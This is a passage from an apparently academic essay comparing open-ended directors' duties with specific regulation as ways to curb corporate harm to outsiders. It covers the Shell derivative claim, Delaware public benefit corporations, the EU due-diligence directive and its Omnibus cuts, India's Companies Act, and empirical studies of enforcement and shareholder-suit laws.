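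In March 2025, after several prominent companies left the state or threatened to, Delaware's legislature made it easier for directors and controlling shareholders to protect transactions in which they have a conflict of interest. The same law narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records before suing. They can now usually obtain formal documents, such as minutes and board presentations, but can obtain emails only if the formal documents are missing. A shareholder who has to show what the directors knew must therefore begin with papers the board approved or management wrote for it. The bill became law little more than a month after its introduction, which supports Laster's claim about competition between states.

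### Section 172 and the case against Shell

Britain does not have Delaware's exculpation clauses or the competition between American states. The Companies Act voids any provision that exempts a director from liability for negligence or breach of duty, though companies may buy insurance. Section 172 also requires directors to have regard to the community and the environment, so it is a good test of how far an open-ended duty can go.

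ClientEarth, an environmental law charity, bought 27 shares in the oil company Shell and sought permission in 2023 to bring a derivative claim against Shell's directors. It argued that their climate strategy breached section 172 and the separate duty of care. Institutional investors with more than 12 million shares supported the claim. The charity also relied on a Dutch court's 2021 order that Shell cut its net emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030.

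To make the general duty more specific, ClientEarth proposed narrower duties, such as giving climate risk appropriate weight and adopting a strategy reasonably likely to meet Shell's own targets. Mr Justice Trower rejected them, holding that they would conflict with the directors' task of balancing competing considerations and that the weight of each was for the directors to decide. A court asks whether directors honestly believed that they were promoting the company's success, and interferes only if no reasonable director could have reached their decision. ClientEarth's evidence came largely from one of its own lawyers, and the judge saw no accepted method for meeting the targets that would give a court a standard for assessing Shell's plan.

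The judge also doubted ClientEarth's motives. A shareholder who brings a derivative claim is supposed to act for the company, and ClientEarth, with 27 shares and a public campaign, seemed to have another purpose. Outsiders who buy a few shares to gain standing will often face this difficulty, because their aim of protecting outsiders counts against them. The court ordered ClientEarth to pay Shell's costs, and the Court of Appeal refused to hear an appeal.

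In the Dutch case, campaigners sued Shell itself under the ordinary law of civil wrongs, which let them represent the public without being shareholders. That standard was also open-ended, and an appeal court removed the 45% target in November 2024. But the court accepted that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions, which is more than ClientEarth obtained under section 172.

Parliament has made one part of section 172 more specific. Since 2019, large companies have had to publish a statement of how their directors had regard to the listed matters. Readers can at least check whether the statement exists, but a company can meet the requirement with a few pages of generalities.

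### Public benefit corporations

In the 1980s, American states began to pass constituency statutes, which permit directors to consider employees, communities and others but do not generally require it. New York's statute provides that it creates no duty towards the groups it mentions.

Delaware went further in 2013 with the public benefit corporation. The statute, which Laster quotes, requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of "those materially affected by the corporation's conduct" and a public benefit named in the charter. DuPont's neighbours would have counted as materially affected. As written, this duty is close to the pluralistic one that Bebchuk and Tallarita discussed, because outsiders' interests count even when serving them does not benefit shareholders.

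Directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Under the statute, they owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and together they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. ClientEarth's 27 shares would not have been enough. A neighbour with poisoned water would have to rely on tort law, as she would with any other company.

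The company must report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but the statute does not require an outside check. Courts have decided few disputes over the balance, so lawyers have little idea what would count as a breach.

The public benefit corporation form is more useful to directors who already want to protect outsiders. If they buy an expensive precaution, a shareholder cannot win a lawsuit just by showing that the precaution reduced profits. The form also relaxes the *Revlon* rule, so a board selling the company can turn down the highest bidder to protect the mission. Several AI developers have adopted the form for reasons like these. But shareholders still elect the directors, and since 2020 a simple majority of the voting shares has been enough to turn a public benefit corporation back into an ordinary one.

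### The European directive

In February 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on companies' responsibility for human rights and the environment that combined an open-ended director duty with specific regulation. Article 25 would have required directors, when acting in the company's best interest, to take account of the consequences of their decisions for "sustainability matters", including human rights and climate change, over the short, medium and long term. Most of the other articles applied to companies, which would have to look for specified kinds of harm in their own operations and supply chains and act on what they found.

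Article 25 had drawn criticism before the Commission published it. A 2020 study for the Commission blamed directors' short-term thinking for companies' neglect of sustainability. Mark Roe, Holger Spamann and two colleagues replied that the study confused short-termism with external harm. A company can pollute profitably for decades, as DuPont did, so getting directors to think further ahead may not help its neighbours. The Commission's own Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the evidence behind its proposals, twice gave the draft impact assessment a negative opinion.

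National governments raised a more basic objection. In December 2022 the Council, which represents them, deleted Article 25, explaining that member states considered it an inappropriate interference with national rules on directors' duties and thought it might undermine the duty to act in the company's best interest. The final directive, adopted in June 2024, omitted the article.

The obligations on companies survived, although negotiators raised the size thresholds. They applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in worldwide turnover, and to foreign companies with the same turnover inside the EU. An annex listed the rights and prohibitions covered. A company had to identify actual and potential harm, prevent or end it, accept complaints from people affected and adopt a climate transition plan. Regulators could impose fines, and each country had to set the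 maximum fine at 5% of worldwide turnover or higher. People harmed by a company's intentional or negligent breach could claim compensation, so a worker or neighbour abroad would not have needed to be a shareholder to have a claim.

The EU then cut back the obligations before any company had to comply. The Commission proposed the changes in February 2025 as part of an "Omnibus" package to reduce regulatory burdens, and governments gave final approval in February 2026.

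| | 2024 directive | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450m turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5bn turnover |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Removed |
| Fines | Maximum of at least 5% of turnover | Maximum capped at 3% |
| Compensation for victims | Common EU rules | Left to national law |
| Companies must comply from | 2027 to 2029, by size | July 2029 |

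This history gives some support to those who favor statutes. The vague duty in Article 25 lasted ten months before the Council deleted all of it, and the final directive did not restore it. The specific obligations became law, and a reduced version remains, with a list of required acts and a regulator to enforce them. The history also weakens the argument that vague duties are easier to pass because nobody yet knows what they will require. Governments defeated Article 25 before any court had applied it, because they objected to the EU interfering with directors' duties at all.

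But the specific version was also vulnerable. Because it named the companies covered and the acts required, businesses could work out what it would cost them and lobby for particular cuts, and legislators could change an employee threshold or delete an article without giving up the directive's stated aim. People hurt by companies with between 1,000 and 5,000 employees lost the directive's protection. Specific regulation therefore needs continued political support after it passes, and the Omnibus shows that a majority can lose interest in under two years.

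### Advice that never reaches a court

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from judgments, settlements and legislative texts. If a duty works mainly through legal advice, these sources would miss much of its effect, because directors who follow their lawyers' advice and avoid a disaster do not usually appear in law reports.

After the 2021 Boeing ruling, Holland & Knight's *Recent Delaware Decision Highlights Heightened Board Oversight Requirements in Caremark Cases* (2021) advised boards to review their internal reporting and the oversight duties in their committees' charters. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) gave similar advice about safety and added that boards should document their efforts in a form they can show to shareholders who request records. The oversight duty may have changed what thousands of boards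 discuss, even though it almost never produces a judgment against a director.

It may also have changed only what directors write down. Boeing's directors had excellent records when the door plug came off, and they won the case because of those records. Section 172 raises the same doubt, since a company secretary can note in the minutes that the board had regard to the community, and a court will rarely check whether it did.

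Evidence about statutes has the same gap. Prosecutions and fines show where a rule failed to deter somebody, but a factory that fitted a filter because the law required it produces no court judgment. A count of cases would therefore understate the effects of both statutes and open-ended duties, and the cases provide no way to tell which it would understate more.

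## Statistical studies of directors' discretion and shareholder suits

The effects of a corporate law might appear in company accounts or emissions data even if they never reach a court. American states have changed their corporate laws at different times, so economists can compare companies whose directors came under a new law with those whose directors did not. They have repeatedly done this with constituency statutes and with "universal demand" laws, which make it harder for shareholders to sue directors.

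### Comparing companies before and after a law

The usual method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a state passes a law in 1997, and emissions from companies chartered there fall from 500 tons of carbon dioxide per million dollars of revenue to 480, while emissions from companies chartered elsewhere fall from 520 tons to 460 over the same years. Emissions fell in both groups, so something other than the law was reducing them everywhere. Subtracting the 60-ton fall elsewhere from the 20-ton fall in the state gives an estimate that the law added 40 tons.

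This relies on what economists call the parallel-trends assumption, that both groups would have fallen by 60 tons without the law. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. If they were already drifting apart, the estimated effect of the law will include that drift.

Researchers can try to separate the effects of corporate law from those of pollution law because corporate law depends on where a company is incorporated, while pollution law depends on where its plants are. Two companies with factories on the same river can face the same emission limits even if their directors have different duties. The separation is less clean in practice. Ahn, Patatoukas and Davidoff Solomon, in *Identifying Corporate Governance Effects*, found that most companies under universal demand laws were incorporated in the state where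 they had their headquarters, while Delaware companies dominated the comparison group. A recession in Pennsylvania could therefore look like an effect of Pennsylvania's corporate law.

Comparing many states at once adds another problem, because companies that came under a law early can end up in the comparison group for companies that came under it later. For example, a law might cut emissions by 10 tons in its first year and by another 10 tons in each year after that. If one state passes it in 1990 and another in 1997, emissions fall by 10 tons in both states in 1997, so comparing the two would make the law appear to have no effect. Economists recognised how serious this problem was only around 2021, after many of the studies of corporate law had been published.

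### What directors bargained for when they sold the company

The most direct evidence on constituency statutes comes from the contracts that directors signed when they sold their companies. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examines sales to private equity firms, which buy companies largely with borrowed money and give managers strong incentives to raise financial returns. One study it cites found that employment at listed companies fell by 13% in the two years after such a purchase, relative to similar companies. Directors who cared about employees or the local town therefore had good reason to ask for protection for them.

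The sample covers 110 company sales worth at least $50 million between 2000 and 2019, in 17 states where a constituency statute applied automatically. For each sale, Bebchuk and colleagues used the merger agreement and the document sent to shareholders before their vote to record who received what and whether the beneficiaries could enforce it. The directors were in a position to bargain, since talks with the buyer lasted more than six months on average and the price improved during them in 78% of the deals.

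| Group | What the deals gave them |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | An average of 30% above the earlier share price |
| Executives | A median of $8 million between them in job-related payments, on top of gains on their shares; a promise to keep the chief executive or another top executive in 33% of deals |
| Outside directors | A median of about $1 million between them in payments as directors, on top of gains on their shares; seats on the new board in 16% |
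| Employees | Limits on firing in 3%; pay and benefits maintained, typically for a year, in 68% |
| Customers | One promise to respect an existing privacy policy |
| Suppliers and creditors | Nothing |
| Local communities | A pledge to keep the headquarters in place in 8%; a pledge to continue local investment or giving in 4% |
| Environment | Nothing |

Even the promises to employees were weak. The pay guarantee covered only workers the buyer chose to keep, and 94% of the agreements expressly barred employees and other third parties from enforcing any promise made for their benefit. When investors bought the food company Heinz, the document sent to shareholders called Pittsburgh the "global home" of the brand. Two months after the sale closed, the company announced 600 job cuts, 350 of them in Pittsburgh.

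Bebchuk and colleagues considered whether the result arose because directors were unsure what the statutes allowed or feared that shareholders would vote down a deal with a lower price. They judged both explanations unlikely and attributed the result to directors' incentives, as Bebchuk and Tallarita had predicted.

The study has no comparison group, so it cannot measure how much difference the statutes made, but it can set an upper limit on their effect. If only 3% of deals limited firing, the statutes cannot have raised that share by more than three percentage points. This limit applies only to completed sales, because the sample would not include a board that turned away a bidder to protect the town.

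The result is also less informative about external harm than about employees. Only Texas's statute mentioned the environment, and it governed 7% of the deals. A contract to sell a company is also unlikely to contain an emission limit, since the buyer remains subject to environmental law. Statutes governing 54% of the deals did mention the "local community", the group closest to DuPont's neighbours, but communities received a few vague pledges about offices and donations. The result is strong evidence that permission alone does not make directors bargain for outsiders when they sell a company. A board deciding whether to buy an incinerator might behave differently, because it faces a smaller cost and expects to remain in charge.

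### Loans, patents and taxes

Studies that compare companies across states suggest that the same statutes did change how companies behave. Gao, Li and Ma, in *Stakeholder Orientation and the Cost of Debt* (2020), found that lenders charged companies significantly lower interest margins after their states adopted constituency statutes. Lenders worry that directors who serve only shareholders will take gambles in which shareholders keep the winnings and lenders share the losses, and they worry less when directors have more freedom to consider lenders. Flammer and Kacperczyk reported in 2016 that companies obtained more patents after their states adopted the statutes, and other inventors cited those patents more often. They argued that the statutes protected managers who invested in research that pays off slowly.

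This looks inconsistent with the sale contracts, where creditors received nothing. But a board may treat lenders well for shareholders' sake, because doing so can let the company borrow more cheaply. Cremers, Guernsey and Sepe (2019), in *Stakeholder Orientation and Firm Value*, found that the statutes significantly raised shareholder value, most of all at larger, more complex or more innovative companies. If that is right, directors used their freedom to make deals that benefited both sides. People who live downstream of a factory have no such deal to offer, and loan costs don't measure how much the factory pollutes the river.

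Wu and Ye's *Do Constituency Statutes Deter Tax Avoidance?* (2019) comes closer to external harm, because it treats tax avoidance as a cost that companies impose on the public. It compares the five years before each statute with the five years after, and finds that companies' current tax bills rose by 2.8 percentage points of income, from an average of 27.8%. The increase came mainly from retailers, companies with plenty of cash or easy access to it, and companies headquartered in states with more civic engagement and more organ donors. That pattern fits a law that only gives permission, because such a law should matter most where managers already want to use that permission.

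But Wu and Ye found no effect on total tax expense, which adds the tax a company has postponed to the tax it owes now. If current tax rose and the total did not, companies may have postponed less tax without reducing the amount they avoided permanently. The effect on cash taxes paid was weak. Wu and Ye attribute this to companies having reported that figure only since 1987, when many states had already acted or were about to.

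Leung, Song and Chen (2019), in *Does Bank Stakeholder Orientation Enhance Financial Stability?*, found that banks took significantly less risk after states adopted constituency statutes. This is the most encouraging result on these statutes for supporters of open-ended duties. It suggests that a board may take less risk once the law stops treating shareholders as its only concern, even if nobody can sue to make it do so. The most likely reason is that depositors and lenders also want a bank to be cautious, so outsiders benefit when the board considers people who have contracts with the bank. The interests of outsiders and contract partners do not overlap in this way at a chemical plant whose customers and lenders are content.

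All these comparisons are hard to interpret because states passed most constituency statutes in the 1980s and early 1990s, when they were also passing laws against hostile takeovers. A company that became more cautious in 1989 may have been responding to its new protection from bidders rather than to the constituency statute. Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, showed that the effect of any one antitakeover law depends on the state's other laws, the defences a company already had and court decisions. When they rechecked nine earlier studies with controls for that context, the conclusions changed.

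They also pointed out that some companies lobbied for these laws. Norton, for example, persuaded Massachusetts to pass one. A study that treats that law as independent of Norton's situation would be measuring how a company behaves when it faces a hostile takeover bid, with or without the law.

Baker (2025), in *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions*, applied current statistical methods to antitakeover statutes and found scant evidence that they had any consistent effect on companies. He thinks the statutes add little because any board can already adopt a "poison pill", which lets other shareholders buy new shares at a discount if a hostile bidder acquires too large a stake. His abstract does not mention constituency statutes, which let directors consider the interests of people other than shareholders, but similar reasoning could apply. Those statutes may change very little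 because the business judgment rule already gives boards much of the same freedom.

### When suing directors becomes harder

Universal demand laws require all shareholders to ask the board before bringing a derivative suit, without the exception that states such as Delaware allow. According to Ahn and colleagues, 23 states passed such laws between 1989 and 2005. If the threat of derivative suits makes directors protect outsiders, companies in those states should have started to treat outsiders worse.

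Some studies suggest that companies treated outsiders worse after the passage of laws discouraging shareholder suits. *Litigation pressure and pollution* (Ahmed and Mertzanis, 2025) estimated that greenhouse-gas emissions were 48% higher after the laws, using data on S&P 500 companies from 1993 to 2020. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Social Responsibility* (Freund, Nguyen and Phan, 2023) found that companies' ratings for social responsibility fell, and concluded that companies do good works partly as protection against lawsuits. *The Boeing Lesson* (Hoffmann, Cheong and colleagues, 2024) found that companies became less likely to recall products, which it regards as an unintended consequence of discouraging frivolous suits.

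Other researchers used the same laws and found the reverse. *Shareholder litigation rights and ESG controversies* (2022) reports that public controversies over companies' environmental, social and governance conduct fell by 40.85%. Its explanation is that managers who are safe from lawsuits prefer a "quiet life" and avoid risky or contentious projects. Park, Lange and Jeon (2025), in *How shareholder litigation risk influences firm orientation toward stakeholders*, found that companies did more for stakeholders, which is hard to reconcile with the falling ratings Freund and colleagues observed.

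The findings conflict most over carbon. *Shareholder litigation and carbon emissions* (Treepongkaruna, Boonlert-U-Thai and colleagues, 2025) reports that emissions fell by 19%. That figure is the estimated fall in the natural logarithm of emissions per dollar of revenue, 0.391, divided by the logarithm's standard deviation, 2.06. Converting the logarithm back gives a fall of about 32% in emissions per dollar. A company's total emissions can rise while its emissions per dollar fall, but this would reconcile a 48% rise with a 32% fall only if the laws had more than doubled companies' revenue.

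Treepongkaruna and colleagues' data begin in 2002, but the last of the laws passed in 2005. They compare each company with itself over time, so only companies in the few states that passed laws in those last years have data from both before and after. Most of the 23 states had acted earlier, so their companies could serve only as a comparison group, which again raises the problem of comparing against companies the laws had already affected. Treepongkaruna and colleagues also estimated that unmeasured influences would have to be 0.67 to 1.15 times as strong as the measured ones to explain away the result, and researchers usually want a figure above 1.

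Even without these contradictions, the outcomes are poor measures of external harm. A company can raise its rating by improving its policies and programmes without reducing its emissions. Controversy counts include only the harm that people hear about, so DuPont would have had a clean record on PFOA in 1984 while the harm was growing. Lawsuits also produce controversies, because they force documents into the open for journalists to report. A law that discouraged suits could therefore reduce the number of controversies without improving conduct. Product recalls are similarly ambiguous, since a fall could mean that companies were hiding defects or making fewer of them.

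### Whether the laws reduced the number of suits

All of these studies depend on the law reducing the risk of a derivative suit, and on managers noticing and then changing what they do about emissions, recalls or social programmes. In *The need to validate exogenous shocks*, Donelson, Kettell and colleagues (2022) tested the first of these conditions. They collected derivative suits against listed American companies from 1996 to 2015 and found that universal demand laws had no meaningful effect on how often shareholders brought them.

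If companies faced as many suits after the laws as before, the 48% rise in emissions, the 40.85% fall in controversies and the lower responsibility ratings are not evidence of what happens when suits become rarer. Something else that differed between the states probably caused these changes. The lack of a real effect would also explain why researchers can find large effects in opposite directions, since the results would depend on which years, companies and controls each team happened to choose.

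The laws' content and history are reasons to expect no effect. Toynbee (2021), in a summary with the same title, explains that a shareholder whose request the board refuses can still sue by arguing that the refusal was improper. The drafters intended to focus courts on the board's reasons, not to stop derivative suits. States usually adopted the requirement as part of a general overhaul of their corporate law, with little sign that legislators thought it important, and not every state enforces it.

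One reply from defenders of the earlier studies is that managers may have changed their behaviour because they believed the laws protected them, even if they did not. Donelson and colleagues looked for such changes in companies' accounting, disclosure, executive pay and governance. They found some, but these disappeared after small adjustments to the statistical model, and in many cases the change had begun before the law.

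The other reply is that the number of suits may have fallen. The economist Ian Appel found a significant drop between 1994 and 2010. Donelson and colleagues traced the differences between states to trends that were not parallel before the laws. Ahn and colleagues suggest that frivolous suits may instead have fallen while well-founded ones rose, leaving the total unchanged. The laws might then have affected managers in ways that a count of suits would miss, although it is unclear why fewer frivolous suits would lead anyone to pollute more.

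A study that finds no significant effect also does not show that there was none, particularly when the events are rare. If one company in a hundred faces a derivative suit each year and a law halves that rate, a sample of 110 companies would go from about one suit a year to about one every two years, a change that is easy to miss. But the same arithmetic is a reason to doubt the studies of emissions, since it is hard to believe that a company would raise its emissions by half because its yearly chance of such a suit fell from 1% to 0.5%.

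Ahn and colleagues showed in detail how the method can go wrong. Appel had reported that companies adopted more defences against takeovers and shareholder votes after the laws. Ahn and colleagues found only 110 affected companies with usable data, of which 20 seemed to have added defences. When they checked the dates of the 23 defences involved, they found that companies had adopted 16 of them at least a year before the law. The database had recorded these late because its surveys were several years apart. The companies had also trailed the market by as much as 38% over the previous two years, which is a more convincing reason to fear a takeover than a change in court procedure.

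Nobody has checked the emissions, recall or ratings results in the same detail, so some of them may turn out to be right. Part of Freund and colleagues' study is already stronger than the rest because it uses a federal appeals court ruling to which Donelson and colleagues' criticism does not apply. The ruling made securities class actions, in which investors claim that a company misled them, harder to bring in western states. The result gives some support to Pargendler's argument that rules protecting investors also benefit the public, but it still depends on ratings and concerns a different kind of suit from one that enforces directors' duties.

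Delaware never passed a universal demand law, so none of these studies observed what happens when suits under its oversight duty become harder to bring. According to Toynbee, most standalone derivative suits concern excessive pay, bad mergers or deals with insiders. Even a reliable finding about those suits would therefore tell us little about cases like Boeing's. The closest thing to a test is Delaware's 2025 decision to restrict shareholders' access to company records, since oversight claims depend on those records. Little data has accumulated since then, and companies were leaving the state at the same time, so the comparison group may include the companies that most wanted to avoid being sued.

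## Field studies of inspections, fines and mandates

Safety and pollution rules are easier to study than directors' duties, because agencies record which workplaces they inspected or which mills they fined, and when. Economists who study directors' duties have to infer from tax bills or emissions whether a new law changed how directors behave.

### Random inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency inspected randomly chosen employers in high-injury industries. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these establishments with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the others, the inspected establishments' injury rates fell by 9.4% and their injury costs fell by 26%. The inspected employers had no detectable losses in jobs, sales or creditworthiness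 and were no more likely to close.

The estimates are imprecise, and the data fit a fall in injuries of anything from 2.1% to 17.7%. The comparison is also less random than the study's title suggests. In a review under the same title, the US Department of Labor explains that the researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew its names, so they built the comparison group themselves. They matched employers by industry and region and left out any that the agency had inspected in the previous two years. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected sites they visited. The department rated the evidence "moderate". But injuries in the two groups had moved together before the inspections, a check that some of the studies of shareholder suits failed.

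Employees differ from outsiders because they have a contract, they can complain or leave, and their employer pays for their injuries through workers' compensation insurance. DuPont, for example, moved its female workers away from PFOA but told the neighbours nothing. The results are still relevant to outsiders, because inspections prevented injuries even where the employer already had a financial reason to prevent them, and the cost was too small to show up in the accounts. A company has less reason to protect its neighbours, so inspectors might find more to correct there. The effect on neighbours would be harder to measure, because an injured worker files a claim soon afterwards, whereas a neighbour's illness may take decades to appear.

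### What a fine does to the mill next door

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills from 1988 to 1996 to study water pollution, a harm that falls on outsiders. Each mill had a permit limiting two common kinds of waste and reported its discharges every month. The mills broke their limits 423 times, and regulators imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000.

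One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by 67% in the following year. Most of the drop came from mills that had not been fined. A mill cannot know in advance how strict its regulator will be, so it watches what happens to others. This effect alone reduced violations by 64% in the first year and 27% in the second. The regulators also issued 44 formal orders and notices that cost the mills no money, and these had no detectable effect. An extra inspection reduced violations, but much less than an extra fine.

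These results are surprising if firms simply weigh the cost of compliance against the expected sanction. Twenty-four fines of $48,000 over 423 violations average about $2,700 per violation, which should hardly worry a large mill. Compliance may have cost little, since Shimshack and Ward attribute most violations to choices about production, maintenance and attention. Managers may also have feared bad publicity or a worse relationship with the regulator.

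Violations were already rare, at about 1.2% of the monthly readings, so a two-thirds cut takes the rate to about 0.4%. Fines also had no detectable effect on how far the remaining violators exceeded their limits. The mills measured their own discharges and so could have underreported violations, but they did not report significantly more in months when an inspector was present, and deliberate misreporting can lead to prison. It is harder to rule out other causes of the drop, because regulators do not issue fines at random. A state that fines a mill may be getting tougher in other ways, or may be reacting to a bad spell that would have ended anyway. Shimshack and Ward controlled for inspections and for each mill's usual record, which removes only part of this doubt.

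Later research mostly supports the earlier findings. *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack 2011) reviews the American evidence and finds consistently that enforcement deters both the targeted firm and others, and that it reduces emissions as well as violations. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* (Shimshack and Alm 2019) also draws on research on tax and workplace safety. It agrees that enforcement deters, but concludes that deterrence has limits and cannot explain everything polluters do.

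Two later studies change the advice to regulators. In the first, *Costly sanctions and the treatment of frequent violators in regulatory settings*, Shimshack and Ward (2018) estimated that an extra sanction deters ten times as many violations when the regulator aims it at infrequent violators. Agencies usually treat frequent violators more harshly, but keeping up a threat against them takes many more fines. Suppose a regulator wants every mill to expect a fine for half of its violations. A mill that breaks its limit ten times a year requires five fines a year, each with its lawyers, negotiations and political complaints. A mill that breaks it once every two years requires one fine every four years. Frequent violators did respond more strongly to pressure, but not by enough to make up for the extra fines. The estimate doesn't account for how much damage each violation does, so a regulator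 might still concentrate on a habitual offender upstream of a town's water supply.

The second study, *Enforcement Spillovers* (Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack, 2017), found that penalties shift some pollution elsewhere. Data on several hundred large manufacturers confirmed that a penalty reduces pollution at other plants under the same state regulator, even in other industries. But plants in the same industry and area that answered to a different regulator polluted more. The likely reason is that the penalised plant produces less and its rivals across the state line take over some of its sales. By a rough calculation, this increase offset as much as 70% of the gains at other plants within the state. Production can thus escape a state's environmental enforcement without anyone moving a factory, much as companies can escape a state's corporate law by reincorporating.

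### Lawsuits and public criticism

Private lawsuits also affect companies other than the defendant. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 87 environmental suits against listed American companies, selected from 1,278 between 2002 and 2020. In each, the defendant was one of the five leading firms in its industry and its shares lost at least 5% relative to what the market would predict. Over the next three years, other companies in the same narrow industry cut their toxic releases by 16.9% relative to companies in related industries. The cuts were largest among the heaviest polluters and among companies whose rival faced claims of harm to human health.

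Unlike the Californian employers, these companies became measurably less profitable. Their return on assets fell by 1.5 percentage points, and it fell most at those that cut pollution most, which suggests they had been saving money at their neighbours' expense. The 87 suits are the most alarming 7% of the total, so an ordinary lawsuit probably has a much smaller effect. The result is also weak evidence on whether a precise law works better than a general one, because people can sue a polluter under either.

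Companies sometimes sue their critics, hoping that legal costs will silence them. Lawyers call such a suit a SLAPP, a "strategic lawsuit against public participation". California passed the first statute against SLAPPs in 1992, and by 2019 more than 30 states had one. These statutes typically let a court dismiss a baseless claim early, pause the exchange of evidence until the court decides, and make a company that loses pay its critic's legal fees.

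Chen, Ke and Kuang (2026), in *Silencing Pollution*, found that companies' toxic emissions fell significantly after states enacted these laws, without a fall in economic activity. They used data on 118,287 company-years from 1990 to 2019 and did not use companies already covered by a law as the comparison group for companies covered later. Emissions fell more where environmental groups were active or the company sold to government. Companies also appointed directors responsible for sustainability and tied executives' pay to environmental and social results. So a narrow procedural statute that does not mention directors seems to have changed what boards did. The effect was weaker where executives' pay depended on short-term targets, which fits Bebchuk and Tallarita's view that directors and executives follow their incentives.

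DuPont's neighbours could not have used such a law in 1984, because critics need to know about a harm before they can publicise it.

### Getting round a specific rule

Firms can pass a compliance test while breaking the rule it is meant to enforce. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Having a precise limit helped to expose the fraud, because researchers could compare it with the exhaust they measured on the road. But the agency had relied on a test whose conditions every manufacturer knew.

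*Enforcing Regulation Under Illicit Adaptation* (2018) studied this kind of evasion in an experiment with Chile's fisheries agency. The experiment randomly varied how inspectors policed markets selling an endangered fish during a seasonal ban, and undercover shoppers checked whether sellers still had it. Inspectors visited 39 groups of markets on a predictable schedule and 44 on an unpredictable one. The study found that unpredictable visits reduced illegal sales much more, and that more frequent visits backfired because sellers learned faster how to hide the fish. American paper mill inspectors, by contrast, discussed each visit with the mill's managers beforehand, and the law prohibited purely random inspections.

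Enforcement can also be sparse, because agencies pay for lawyers and investigators out of tight budgets and do not keep the fines they collect. Shimshack and Ward noted in 2005 that federal workplace inspections had halved between the mid-1980s and 2000, and that the Environmental Protection Agency's civil enforcement had fallen by more than a third in a decade. The public may not notice that it has lost much of its protection, because the statute remains in force.

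A company can also put dangerous operations in a subsidiary that has little money. Under the federal law on contaminated land, some regional appeals courts had made it fairly easy to hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary's clean-up costs. The Supreme Court overruled them in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), which gave parents in those regions more protection but hardly changed the law elsewhere. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared the two groups and found that subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5–9% where parents had gained protection. These subsidiaries invested less in pollution controls, and their production did not detectably change. Akey and Appel traced the increase to the less solvent subsidiaries, as Shavell's judgment-proof model would predict.

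The statute on clean-up costs did not change in 1998, only the set of companies that might have to pay. The finding therefore supports the case for extending liability to parents or shareholders. The 5–9% increase is modest, but subsidiaries remained liable, as did parents that ran the polluting site directly.

A study of large American chemical groups supports the same conclusion. Each additional layer of companies between parent and plant was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This doesn't show that the layers cause the emissions, because a group may add them around a plant that is already dirty. Even then, adding layers would be a way to shield the parent from liability.

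### India's two provisions

India's Companies Act 2013 contains both an open-ended director duty and a specific mandate. Section 166, which the Income Tax Department's *Duties of directors* (2013) reproduces, requires directors to act in good faith for the benefit of the members and in the best interests of the company, its employees, the shareholders, "the community and ...". The British section 172, by contrast, requires directors to consider the community only as part of promoting the company's success for its shareholders. A director who breaches section 166 faces a fine of 100,000 to 500,000 rupees (about $1,500 to $7,700 at mid-2010s exchange rates).

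*Directors Duties towards Stakeholders in India* (Majumdar, 2025) concludes that Indian directors' duty to stakeholders, in its present form, is unlikely to have any meaningful impact. The duty does not rank the groups it lists, and employees and neighbours have no way to enforce it. Many Indian companies also have a dominant shareholder who controls the board.

In December 2025 India's Supreme Court described the duty in stronger terms, saying that section 166 had "dismantled" the narrow view that directors serve only shareholders, as quoted by TaxTMI. The court also held that corporate social responsibility includes environmental responsibility (LiveLaw, *Corporate Social Responsibility Must Include Environmental Responsibility*, 2025). But the case was about restrictions on power companies in the habitat of the great Indian bustard, an endangered bird, and nobody was suing a director.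 The International Bar Association's *Boardroom promises to courtroom realities* points out that India's air, water and environmental protection statutes already provide a direct legal basis for environmental claims.

Section 135 is much more precise. It applies to companies with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees, sales of at least 10 billion or a net profit of at least 50 million (about $770,000). The board must set up a committee on social responsibility and see that the company spends at least 2% of its average profit over three years on causes such as education, health or the environment. At first, a company that spent less only had to explain why. Since 2021 it has had to pay the unspent money into a government fund or set it aside for a continuing project.

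Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, studied the year to March 2015, the first under Section 135 of India's Companies Act. The share of companies reporting spending on corporate social responsibility rose by about 33 percentage points more among those the section covered than among others. Part of the increase may be better reporting, because most companies had not had to disclose this spending before. The hundred largest already had to disclose it, and Dharmapala and Khanna found complete figures for 55 of them.

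| Spending before the law | Companies | Average share of profit, before and after | Total, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | 45 | 0.8% to 1.5% | 14.1bn to 22.6bn rupees |
| 2% or more | 10 | 2.7% to 2.2% | 16.4bn to 13.0bn rupees |

Total spending rose by about 16%, but the 2% minimum seems to have become a target for companies that had been more generous. The evidence for this comes from ten companies with no comparison group, and high spenders often drift back towards the average anyway. Dharmapala and Khanna tested whether that drift explained the cuts. The typical large company spent about 1% before the law, so if drift were the cause, companies between 1% and 2% should have cut back too, but they increased their spending. After the law, many companies clustered at exactly 2%. They reported the same pattern in the version they published in 2018, and later research found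 it again.

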